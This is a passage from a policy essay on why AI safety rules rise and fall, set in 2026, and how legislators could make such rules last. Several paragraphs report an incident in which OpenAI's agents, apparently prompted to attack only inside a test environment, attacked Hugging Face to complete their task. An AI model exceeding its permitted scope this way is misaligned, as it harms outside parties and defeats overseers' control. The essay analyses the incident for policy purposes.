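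Downs's theory suggests that this difference will persist, because millions of households see their electricity bill every month and hardly anyone has encountered a rogue AI agent. A member of Congress could therefore satisfy many worried voters by regulating data centres without regulating frontier models. Limits on data centres might slow the training of new models a little, but they would slow safe and dangerous models equally.

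### No new federal duty, and a threatened veto

By 4 December, the incidents had apparently not led to any binding federal duty on frontier developers. Two weeks earlier, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) had found little movement towards putting new standards into law. On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) still described AI action as something Democrats would pursue next year. Trump's review of models and his accord with the companies are voluntary.

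Developers do have to obey general law. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws, and suggest that the companies' finances may explain their calls for a slowdown better than safety concerns do. Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, but laws on hacking, fraud and defective products mostly let authorities and victims act after harm occurs, and do little about an unreleased model whose safety is in doubt.

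The new Congress will be more eager to act, but Trump will still be president. Before the election he threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. In mid-September he said that existing powers were enough to deal with technology companies, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Passing a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, which would require only four Republicans. Democrats could probably find four for a moderate bill, since several Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills, but finding 11 who would defy Trump would be much harder.

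A more likely route is to bargain with Trump. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the annual defence bill because he wants the money. West was talking about this year's limits on chip exports, but Democrats could try the same with a frontier safety rule in 2027. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, Sanders told McQue that Trump may be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day". A law he signed would stay in force even if he changed his mind again.

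The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found both parties divided internally on AI, with proposals ranging from audits to a permanent ban. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and help write bills. The caucus has no power over companies, but it could keep some members interested after news coverage fades.

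### The debate over warning shots

Carlsmith expected warning shots (small early failures) to prompt people to act in time. Thalidomide is a good precedent, since it harmed few Americans but Congress changed the law for every new drug. In 2026, within days of an attack that hurt nobody, members of both parties proposed powers to stop AI systems. OpenAI itself asked California for stricter rules that year.

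It is also too early to say that the incidents have failed to produce a law. By 4 December, about twenty weeks had passed since the attack. Dodd–Frank took 22 months, and a similar interval after July 2026 would end in May 2028. WilmerHale expects a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and give lawmakers room for more sweeping measures.

One reason for doubt is that people get used to small failures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA's engineers found damaged seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights. Because those flights had returned safely, the engineers came to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Escaped agents could become routine in the same way if each new case ends without casualties. Concern was still rising in September,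 but a few months is too little time to show whether it will last.

People can also disagree about what an incident means. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that in July a system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He is partly right, because OpenAI had prompted its models to attempt complex attacks. But the attacks were meant to stay inside the test environment, and a system that attacks an outside company to complete its task is a serious problem even if it is following instructions. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks talk of kill switches shows how little some people understand, since agents cannot yet seize computers and stop people from shutting them down.

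If people blame AI for failures it did not cause, they may take the next real incident less seriously. In November, outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN increased public concern about cyberattacks and AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then said that an investigation had found no cyberattack, according to Giella.

Lawmakers can understand an incident correctly and still choose the wrong rule. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a company that knows its system is misbehaving and cannot or will not stop it. In July the more basic problem seems to have been detecting the cause, since Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as responsible. A shutdown switch is useless until someone knows which system to switch off. Gates prefers mandatory monitoring, which fits the July attack better. Thierer also worries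 that companies would do just enough to satisfy the government and stop competing on safety.

This objection is strong against the Kill Switch Act as written, but it does not show that legislating after an accident is a mistake. Kefauver's bill was mostly about drug prices, which had nothing to do with thalidomide. The law still worked well because it gave the FDA a general power to withhold approval, which the agency could use against dangers nobody had foreseen in 1962. A narrow rule about shutting down rogue agents would be much less adaptable.

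Attention may also move elsewhere. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, then got his job back after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. On 3 December he appeared before a Senate committee, while members of both parties were trying to amend the defence bill to limit chip sales.

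The scandal meets Kingdon's conditions much better than the agents' attack does. Several chip bills were already before Congress, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions, which could go into a defence bill that Trump could hardly refuse to sign. Steinhauser gave at least a couple of the chip measures as high as a 65 percent chance of passing. Congress's first major AI law since the attack on Hugging Face may therefore be about exports to China.

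## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases differ most in who could undo each measure and how many people had to agree to it.

| Case and instrument | Did it bind developers? | Who could undo it | What happened | How long that took | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, to report on their largest models | The president alone | Trump revoked it on his first day | Less than 15 months from signing | Government testing; the 10^26 threshold, now in state laws |
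| Summit declarations and company commitments | No | Any participant | Governments stopped mentioning catastrophic risk | 15 months, from Bletchley to Paris | A scientific report, a network of institutes, company safety frameworks |
| Britain's promised frontier AI bill | No | The government | Ministers kept postponing it | More than two years so far | AISI's voluntary testing |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Parliament and Council together | They delayed the high-risk duties and kept the frontier ones | 250 days from proposal to amendment | Frontier duties; the power to withdraw a model |
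| China's interim measures | Yes, for services open to the public | The agencies that issued them | Regulators kept them and added other rules | In force for more than three years | Approval before launch, mostly of content |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, in California since January 2026 | State legislatures, Congress or the courts | Legislators enacted them without a power to stop a release | 29 months from SB 1047's introduction to Illinois's act | Published plans and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
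| Federal attempts to override state laws | No; they targeted the states | Congress, or the president for Executive Order 14365 | None has overridden the frontier laws | 19 months since the first attempt | A litigation task force; the pending FRONTIER Act |
| The Trump administration's oversight in 2026 | Only through the June directive to Anthropic | The president or the Commerce Secretary | The department lifted the directive; the other measures are voluntary | 18 days | Testing agreements, voluntary review, the White House accord |
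| Congress's response to the 2026 incidents | No | Congress has enacted nothing to undo | No safety bill became law | About 20 weeks since the attack | Bills to reintroduce; a House caucus |

A measure's legal form determined how quickly officials could end it, but not whether they wanted to. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with a signature, while Chinese agencies have kept interim measures that they could have withdrawn almost as easily.

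In the United States, the power to stop a release has been the hardest provision to enact. Newsom vetoed the bill that contained it, New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act, and senators could not agree on it in September 2026. Government testing has been much easier to keep. CAISI continued after a change of president, as AISI did after a change of prime minister, perhaps because neither institute can order a company to do anything.

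These cases cannot show conclusively what makes political will rise or fall. There are only nine, and they span little more than three years. They also influenced one another, so they provide far fewer than nine independent tests. Trump's election ended the executive order, changed the American position at the summits and, if The Guardian's Labour sources are right, helped to delay the British bill. New York rewrote its law to match California's. Comparing the cases is more useful for ruling out causes that don't fit the timing than for proving that a particular cause was responsible.

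### Change of government

Trump's return to office best explains the American reversal of January 2025. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and no incident or new finding about AI prompted the revocation. The change of president also explains why the United States endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and then refused to sign a much milder text in Paris.

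A change of government explains little in the other cases. The party that promised the British bill has also postponed it, under two prime ministers. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when the AI Act became law and when the Commission proposed to delay it, although the European Parliament had moved to the right in the elections of June 2024. Newsom vetoed one frontier bill and signed another a year later. The Trump administration went from cancelling compulsory reports to asking for models before release.

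### Rivalry with China

Competition with China, which American officials often cite as a reason to avoid binding rules, cannot by itself explain why US policy changed in 2025, because that pressure was fairly constant. The two countries were already competing in October 2023, when Biden required AI developers to report to the government, and both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration days later.

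The competition intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek showed how close Chinese developers had come to American ones. DeepSeek released its model the day Trump revoked the order, so the release could not have influenced the previous year's promise to revoke it. The release may have hardened American policy afterwards.

The cases fit better with the view that rivalry limits how far governments will go. Trump called off the signing of a stricter version of Executive Order 14409 because he feared for the American lead, and China's cabinet dropped its planned AI law while Chinese companies were catching up. But the British delay had more to do with the United States than with China, and California went ahead regardless of China.

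American voters seem to give the AI race with China less weight than their officials do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Still, most of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They also wanted development to slow down, and the United States can do both only if China slows down too.

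### Jumps in capability

Governments twice acted soon after a striking advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the end of 2023 China had issued its interim measures, Biden had signed his executive order and Britain had held the Bletchley summit. In April 2026 the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found drew the Trump administration back into oversight. The EU is a partial exception, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT's release can account only for the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

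Models improved quickly throughout 2025, yet Washington dropped its reporting duty and the Commission proposed its delay, so greater capability does not produce rules by itself. Mythos was unusual because officials could check its findings themselves. DeepSeek's model had nearly the opposite effect in Washington, where many politicians took it as a reason to compete harder.

### Industry money

Technology companies spend heavily to influence lawmakers, but the totals are hard to link to any one law. Federal disclosures show OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta spent about $24 million. Companies do not have to break these sums down by bill, and Meta's covers many subjects besides AI. In May 2026, policy analysts said large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI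 Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

Campaign spending is easier to interpret because two rival networks spent on opposite sides of the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. Elon Musk spent far more than either, at least $445 million.

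The totals are uncertain, particularly for Leading the Future. NOTUS (2026) reports that the group said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its federal filing showed $50.3 million. Part of the gap probably comes from affiliated nonprofits, one of which does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

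Forty-one of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, as did ten of Public First's 17. These counts are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates who were likely to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI groups changed tactics when they met a bipartisan backlash. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

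The largest direct fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much, so money alone did not decide the race. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman abandoned because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

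Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First may get more for its money, since it helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, to the House. As of June, according to Fortune (2026), AI companies were getting "very little in return" across 35 elections.

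This spending came too late to explain the swing of 2025. Leading the Future raised its money after Trump had revoked Biden's order and the Senate had voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state laws. Lobbying could explain some of the other cases, such as the weakening of SB 53 and the shorter review in Executive Order 14409. But the Senate rejected the moratorium even though much of the industry wanted it, and the EU kept its duties for frontier AI despite requests to pause them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department even took a leading developer's newest models off the market.

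Money is probably more effective at preventing laws than at repealing them, because a bill's opponents need to win only once, in either chamber or through a veto. This may help explain why Congress passed nothing in 2026, although the parties' own disagreements could also explain it.

### Public opinion and the thermostat

American polls do not show voters turning against regulation in 2025 and back towards it in 2026, so the swing in political will needs further explanation. In August 2023, two months before Biden's order, 67 percent of respondents to a Pew survey were already concerned that regulation of generative AI would not go far enough, according to Governing (2023).

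Asking the same question repeatedly gives a better idea of how opinion changes. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that gives people a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their views. One question is whether AI programs that make important decisions, such as those in hiring or healthcare, should have to pass a government test before use. In *Industry Regulation* (2026), YouGov asks whether the industry needs more or less regulation, and Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) gives an earlier YouGov result. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, covers similar topics.

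Two other series measure slightly different attitudes. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) tracks confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good.

| Poll and answer | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation: favours a government test before use | 81% (March 2024) | 79% of 1,202 adults (July–August 2025) |
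| YouGov: wants AI "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated | 72% (September 2024) | 79% of 683 adults (March 2026) |
| Navigator Research: wants more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| Pew Research Center: "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% of 5,119 adults (February 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

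Gallup's figures suggest people became less worried about AI for a while. But majorities wanted regulation every year, including 2025, when federal policy moved furthest away from it.

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model gives a reason to expect more movement than this. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, people have a rough sense of how much of a policy they want, and they ask for more when the government provides less than that. The model is a simple subtraction:

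change in demand for more = change in the preferred level − change in actual policy

Suppose the public wants regulation at 8 on a ten-point scale and policy stands at 5. Demand for more regulation is then 3. If a new government cuts policy to 2 and preferences don't change, demand rises to 6. If it later raises policy to 6, demand falls to 2.

Wlezien tested the model on American federal spending on defence and five social areas, using survey data from 1973 to 1991. He measured demand as the percentage of people who thought the government spent too little minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. Demand for further spending fell when Congress appropriated more money and rose when it appropriated less.

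On this model, Americans should have wanted more AI regulation after January 2025. YouGov's seven-point rise fits, though sampling error might produce a rise nearly as large. The Program for Public Consultation asked its question before and after the revocation and found almost no change. Navigator's rise during 2026 seems to be the opposite of what the model predicts, because it came while the White House was resuming oversight and Illinois was enacting its law.

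The model could still be right if the agents' attack on Hugging Face raised the level of regulation people wanted, but nobody can observe that level directly. Wlezien had the same problem with defence spending and used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy. Without a similar proxy for AI, the model can fit almost any poll result.

It also requires people to notice what the government does. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that news coverage usually gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). Coverage may do this for a defence budget, which has a new dollar figure every year. But Trump cancelled Biden's AI order as one item in a long list, and many voters had probably never heard of the order. Support for regulation may have stayed steady partly because most people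 missed the change in policy.

Pew's figures changed more within each party than overall. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. Respondents seem to have reacted to which party held the White House, as one might expect from a question about trust. If they had been reacting to the amount of regulation, both parties would probably have moved in the same direction.

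The largest rise in 2026 was in the importance people gave to AI. When Navigator asked Americans to choose five priorities for the president and Congress, 7 percent chose AI in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Views on the pace of development hardly changed in the meantime. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 63 percent said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64 percent said much the same to AP-NORC in September, although the two polls offered slightly different answer choices.

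Politicians could disregard a large majority in 2025 because few voters cared strongly about the issue. By October 2026, AI had drawn level with crime and taxes but was still far behind inflation, which was at 61 percent. Public opinion helps explain the partial recovery of 2026 but not the earlier fall.

Even a large majority may be less firm than it looks. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 57 percent of voters would ban a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. Polls that mention a trade-off or a specific government power are therefore more informative. In 2025, 80 percent of adults told Gallup that they would keep safety rules even if they slowed AI development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety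 guardrails* (2026) found that 80 percent would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk.

### Was there much to reverse?

Talk of a swing may seem exaggerated, because governments had so few binding rules to abandon. At the end of 2023, only Biden's reporting duty and China's interim measures bound developers in these nine cases. By December 2026, the EU and California also had enforceable duties, with New York and Illinois due to follow in January. Judged only by the number of enacted duties, political will was stronger at the end of the period than at the beginning.

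This is a good objection to any claim of a worldwide collapse, but it leaves out the release bans that passed the California and New York legislatures and never took effect. The United States also lost its only federal reporting duty. American developers now have more duties than in 2023, but weaker ones than the two legislatures passed.

Others would say that the early rules were premature and that governments were right to correct them. China's first draft rules on generative AI and the EU's original timetable for high-risk systems did require more than companies could deliver. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, between 59 and 69 percent of respondents also found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the warning that too much caution would hurt innovation. Respondents found the arguments for regulation even more convincing.

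A correction should keep a rule's purpose and change the part that does not work. China's final measures did this, and so did the EU's delay, provided that legislators keep to the new dates. SB 53 is harder to classify, because it kept the safety plans and dropped the ban. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 was not a correction, because he did not replace the reporting requirement with another duty. By May 2026 his officials were negotiating with developers for access to unreleased models.

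## How to design rules that outlast a change in political will

Legislators can decide how hard a rule will be to remove and how much of it will work without the support of those in office, even though they cannot make their successors care about AI safety. A simple calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much these choices matter.

### How often a rule would be in force

Suppose that each year politicians repeal a rule in force with probability r, and restore a lapsed one with probability s. In the long run restorations must be about as frequent as repeals, because nobody can repeal a rule twice without someone restoring it in between. If p is the share of years in which the rule is in force, then p × r = (1 − p) × s, which gives:

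share of time in force = s / (r + s)

The chance that a rule now in force lasts T years without a break is (1 − r)^T.

| Yearly chance of repeal (r) | Yearly chance of restoration (s) | Long-run share of time in force | Chance of lasting 3 years unbroken | Chance of lasting 10 years unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 86% | 86% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 86% | 60% |

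With r = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the rule is in force most of the time but has only about an even chance of lasting three years without repeal. Lapses last more than three years on average, long enough for developers to release several generations of models. Cutting the yearly risk of repeal to 5 percent raises the chance of lasting three years to 86 percent. The last row is closer to a statute in a country where a minority can block most changes. Such a rule is hard to repeal but just as hard to bring back, so a repeal would last 20 years on average.

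Having several rules helps if they do not all fail at once. If three jurisdictions each have a rule in force 60 percent of the time and decide independently, at least one rule is in force about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the three always move together, the figure is 60 percent. If they move together half the time and independently the other half, it is about 77 percent.

This calculation leaves out weak enforcement and limited reach. Suppose a rule is in force 60 percent of the time, covers the developer 80 percent of the time, and has an enforcer who would act against a dangerous model half the time. It would then stop a dangerous model only 24 percent of the time. Cutting the yearly risk of repeal from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise that to 30 percent, while an enforcer who always acted would raise it to 48 percent. Making a rule last is therefore worth much less if nobody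 is willing or able to use it.

### What usually survives

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), Sharece Thrower applied survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live, to executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Her results support the theory that how long an order lasts depends on both its fixed features and later changes in the political climate. Orders that presidents issue while in conflict with Congress tend to last longer. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them.

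Most executive orders are safer from revocation than Biden's AI order was. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of those issued since 1937, and a typical order has about an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term, or roughly 3 percent a year. But most orders are too routine to be worth attacking, so one that the other party has promised to repeal clearly faces a much higher risk than average. Trump revoked eleven of Obama's orders on taking office in 2017, and cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on a single day in 2025.

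Presidents have revoked 21 percent of orders that directly move or assign government property and staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders. Even when a president revokes such an order, its effects can remain. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had given to local police, and the Defense Department scrapped much of the equipment. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this did not restore the scrapped equipment.

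A government that expects to lose power could spend early on parts of AI oversight that are hard to undo, such as trained testers, secure computers and a record of past incidents. The testing institute set up under Biden outlived his executive order on AI, though it has depended on the goodwill of each Commerce Secretary.

Statutes do not always last either. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a study by Christopher Berry, William Howell and Barry Burden that followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Congress cut, altered or ended them surprisingly often, and more often after control of Congress had changed parties.

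The political scientist Eric Patashnik said on a Niskanen Center podcast that in each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended, and about a 1 percent chance of being ended outright. At those rates, about nine in ten programmes last ten years, and about six in ten do so unaltered. Programmes that last that long are much more likely to continue as they are. If serious weakening counts as repeal, 5 percent therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the yearly risk for an ordinary federal programme.

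A frontier safety rule is probably at greater risk, because it pays nobody a benefit and imposes costs on a few rich companies. Patashnik and Kent Weaver treat that combination of scattered beneficiaries and concentrated losses as a warning sign that a policy will not last.

Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that laws passed when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency were more likely to keep their original form, according to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. But Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, whose work Patashnik described on the podcast, found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only the majority party supported. Both findings can be true, because a compromise between the parties may be clumsy enough to need frequent amendment yet have too many supporters to be repealed. A federal safety law passed in 2027 would have to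 be a bipartisan compromise, so its drafters should expect later amendments and take most care over the provisions whose loss would do the most harm.

### Reforms that create their own supporters

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examines what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them, including tax reform, airline deregulation and emissions trading. He concludes that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and create a new one. Companies and individuals make investments that would lose their value if the reform ended, and its opponents become weaker or divided.

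Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes. New airlines then built their businesses on the right to compete. The tax reform of 1986 was much less durable. It removed many special tax breaks to lower rates for everyone, but Patashnik and Zelizer describe how the first President Bush, who had been vice president when it passed, soon promoted new breaks for companies.

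Steven Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that Patashnik chose to study reforms that serve the general public but have no powerful groups behind them. AI safety rules also fit this description. Patashnik puts little weight on polls taken when a law passes as a guide to whether it will survive, because most people do not follow complicated policies closely, while affected industries know exactly what a policy costs them. Without organised support, the large majorities that want AI regulation may therefore do little to protect a particular audit requirement six years after it becomes law.

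The most likely organised supporters are businesses that gain from the rule. Auditing firms would earn fees, and insurers could price risks more accurately. Banks and hospitals that buy AI systems would get evidence they cannot gather themselves. Developers that had already paid for compliance might prefer keeping the rule to facing a cheaper new rival. There are some signs of such support. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

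Relying on these interests has a drawback. A large developer may defend a rule mainly because small competitors cannot afford to comply with it, and such a developer has no particular reason to keep the rule effective.

### Statutes and early starting dates

A statute is the obvious first step, since repealing it normally requires another majority. In the United States, the obstacles to repeal also make a statute hard to pass. If Congress has a 5 percent chance each year of enacting a federal power to stop releases, the chance that it does so within three years is only 14 percent. An executive order can take effect almost immediately. A sensible president might therefore use one to start hiring the staff and developing the tests that a later statute would need, as long as Congress did not treat the order as a reason to stop working on the statute.

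Avoiding repeal is also not enough. Scheffler (2024) examined what he calls the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. The law survived, but Congress and the courts removed or reduced several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect. Patashnik explains that these included a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs, both of which economists had considered central to the law.

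Scheffler traces these losses partly to what he calls trade-offs between enactment and entrenchment. A concession that wins votes can make the law easier to attack later. Delay is a common example. Opponents accept a duty more readily if it starts in four years, but they then have four years to remove it before anyone has adapted to it. The main benefits of Obama's law took three or four years to arrive, while people noticed its costs immediately.

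The EU postponed the AI duties that had not yet begun, but not those already in force. Illinois's audits could be postponed too, since they don't start until 2028. If legislators need a delay to pass a bill, they would do better to start with a small version of the most important duty than to postpone all of it. A yearly audit of only the three largest developers, for example, would at least establish auditors and working methods that a later legislature would have to dismantle.

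### Agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

American legislators used to protect regulators from changes of president by making them independent, giving agency leaders fixed terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for stated reasons. The Supreme Court ruled out most of this approach in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

By law, a president could remove members of the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025 Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping her did not fit his administration's priorities. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the legal protection was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the FTC uses executive powers when it makes binding rules and investigates and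 penalises companies, and that those who use such powers must answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the ruling explicitly overturned a 1935 precedent that courts had once applied broadly to boards of this kind.

An agency that could stop the release of an AI model would use these powers, so a president could dismiss its leaders at will. The dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, among the agencies now exposed. In a separate case that day, the court voted five to four to let a Federal Reserve governor keep her protection for the time being. But the majority relied on the central bank's special history and held that it does not exercise executive power, and neither reason is likely to apply to a new AI regulator.

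The court left room for protecting an agency that exercises no executive power, so Congress could still try giving fixed terms to the members of a body that only tests models and publishes the results, and leave the decision to stop a release to another department. A president could ignore a bad result but would find it harder to suppress. It is unclear whether judges would accept this, because the court declined to define the limits of executive power.

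Membership rules also need care because, as DLA Piper warns, dismissals can leave a commission with too few members to act. If a commission needs three votes to suspend a model, a president can disable it by dismissing members and appointing nobody. A single official with a named deputy is harder to disable this way, but relies more on one person's judgement. The ruling does not affect state or foreign regulators, which makes overlapping laws more valuable.

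### Automatic triggers and expiry dates

A trigger written in advance leaves officials fewer decisions to make under pressure. For example, if a licensed assessor finds that a model substantially helps a novice make a pathogen, a statute could bar the developer from releasing it until a second assessor confirms that the safeguards work. A company that wanted an exception would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. The FRONTIER Act contains only part of such a trigger. An assessor who finds an imminent danger must refer the case, but the Secretary of Commerce can choose to do nothing.

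Replacing "may" with "must" would also let others enforce the rule. Several American environmental laws allow citizens to sue the federal regulator if it fails to perform a mandatory duty. An AI law could give the same right to state attorneys general.

Legislators can still disable a trigger when they dislike its results. A 1997 formula required automatic cuts to Medicare's payments to doctors when spending grew too quickly. Congress allowed one cut, in 2002, then blocked later ones until it abolished the formula in 2015. Triggers may also make assessors hesitate to report a finding that will automatically cost a client billions, and developers may train models to pass the particular test named in the law.

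A sunset clause makes a rule less durable by ending it on a set date unless legislators renew it. Suppose a safety law expires every three years and has an 80 percent chance of renewal each time. Its chance of lasting nine years is 64 percent, about the same as for a permanent law with a 5 percent yearly risk of repeal. If each renewal is only 60 percent likely, the chance falls to 36 percent. Opponents can also end the law by blocking a renewal vote, which is easier than winning a vote to repeal it.

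A private company's duty under a law ends when the law expires, because there is no government funding to keep it going. Federal programmes can continue after their legal authority expires because Congress keeps funding them. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, complains that this happens often.

Patashnik advises putting short time limits on benefits with well-organised supporters, who will demand renewal, and making policies with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible, or at least giving them a decade. If Congress overrides state AI laws, it could apply this advice with a sunset clause that ends the override after three years but leaves the federal safety duties in place. Companies that wanted one national rule would then have to ask for a renewal, and safety advocates could demand something in return. The June 2026 draft would have ended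 the override and the safety duties together, giving neither side such an advantage.

### Money

Officials can defeat a rule without repealing it by refusing to fund its enforcement. Stuart Kasdin, who studied how federal budgeting affects programmes, told the same Niskanen Center podcast that programmes survive better when they use the tax system or entitlements, which pay anyone who qualifies, than when Congress must approve their spending every year.

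An AI regulator could come close to that security by charging developers fees. Ten large companies paying $10 million each would cover the $100 million a year that the June draft proposed for federal testing, and $10 million is a small amount for a company that spends billions on training. But the regulator would depend on those companies for its income, so the law should set the fees and make them compulsory.

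Protected funding works only if the regulator's leaders want the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the financial crisis, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. In 2025 its acting head requested no money for one quarter, and Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

### Lawsuits and licensed auditors

Liability moves part of the enforcement from officials to injured people and judges. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can sue whether or not the president cares about AI safety. The prospect of such lawsuits also gives a developer, its investors and its insurers a reason to take precautions before release.

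Under American law, an employer is usually liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, but the Cato Institute points out that this does not apply when an AI agent causes the harm. It suspects that existing law would work particularly badly for agents a company uses internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face. A short statute could make the developer liable for such an agent as it would be for an employee. Cato favours exploring this even though it opposes heavy regulation, so liability may attract supporters who would reject a new regulator.

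Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. If a company worth $10 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most 1 percent of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them far too little reason to be careful. Victims may also struggle to prove which system caused the harm, and a lawsuit after a pandemic comes too late. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could pay for the largest. Legislators can also take away the right to sue. In 2005, after several American cities had sued gun makers, Congress protected the industry from most such claims.

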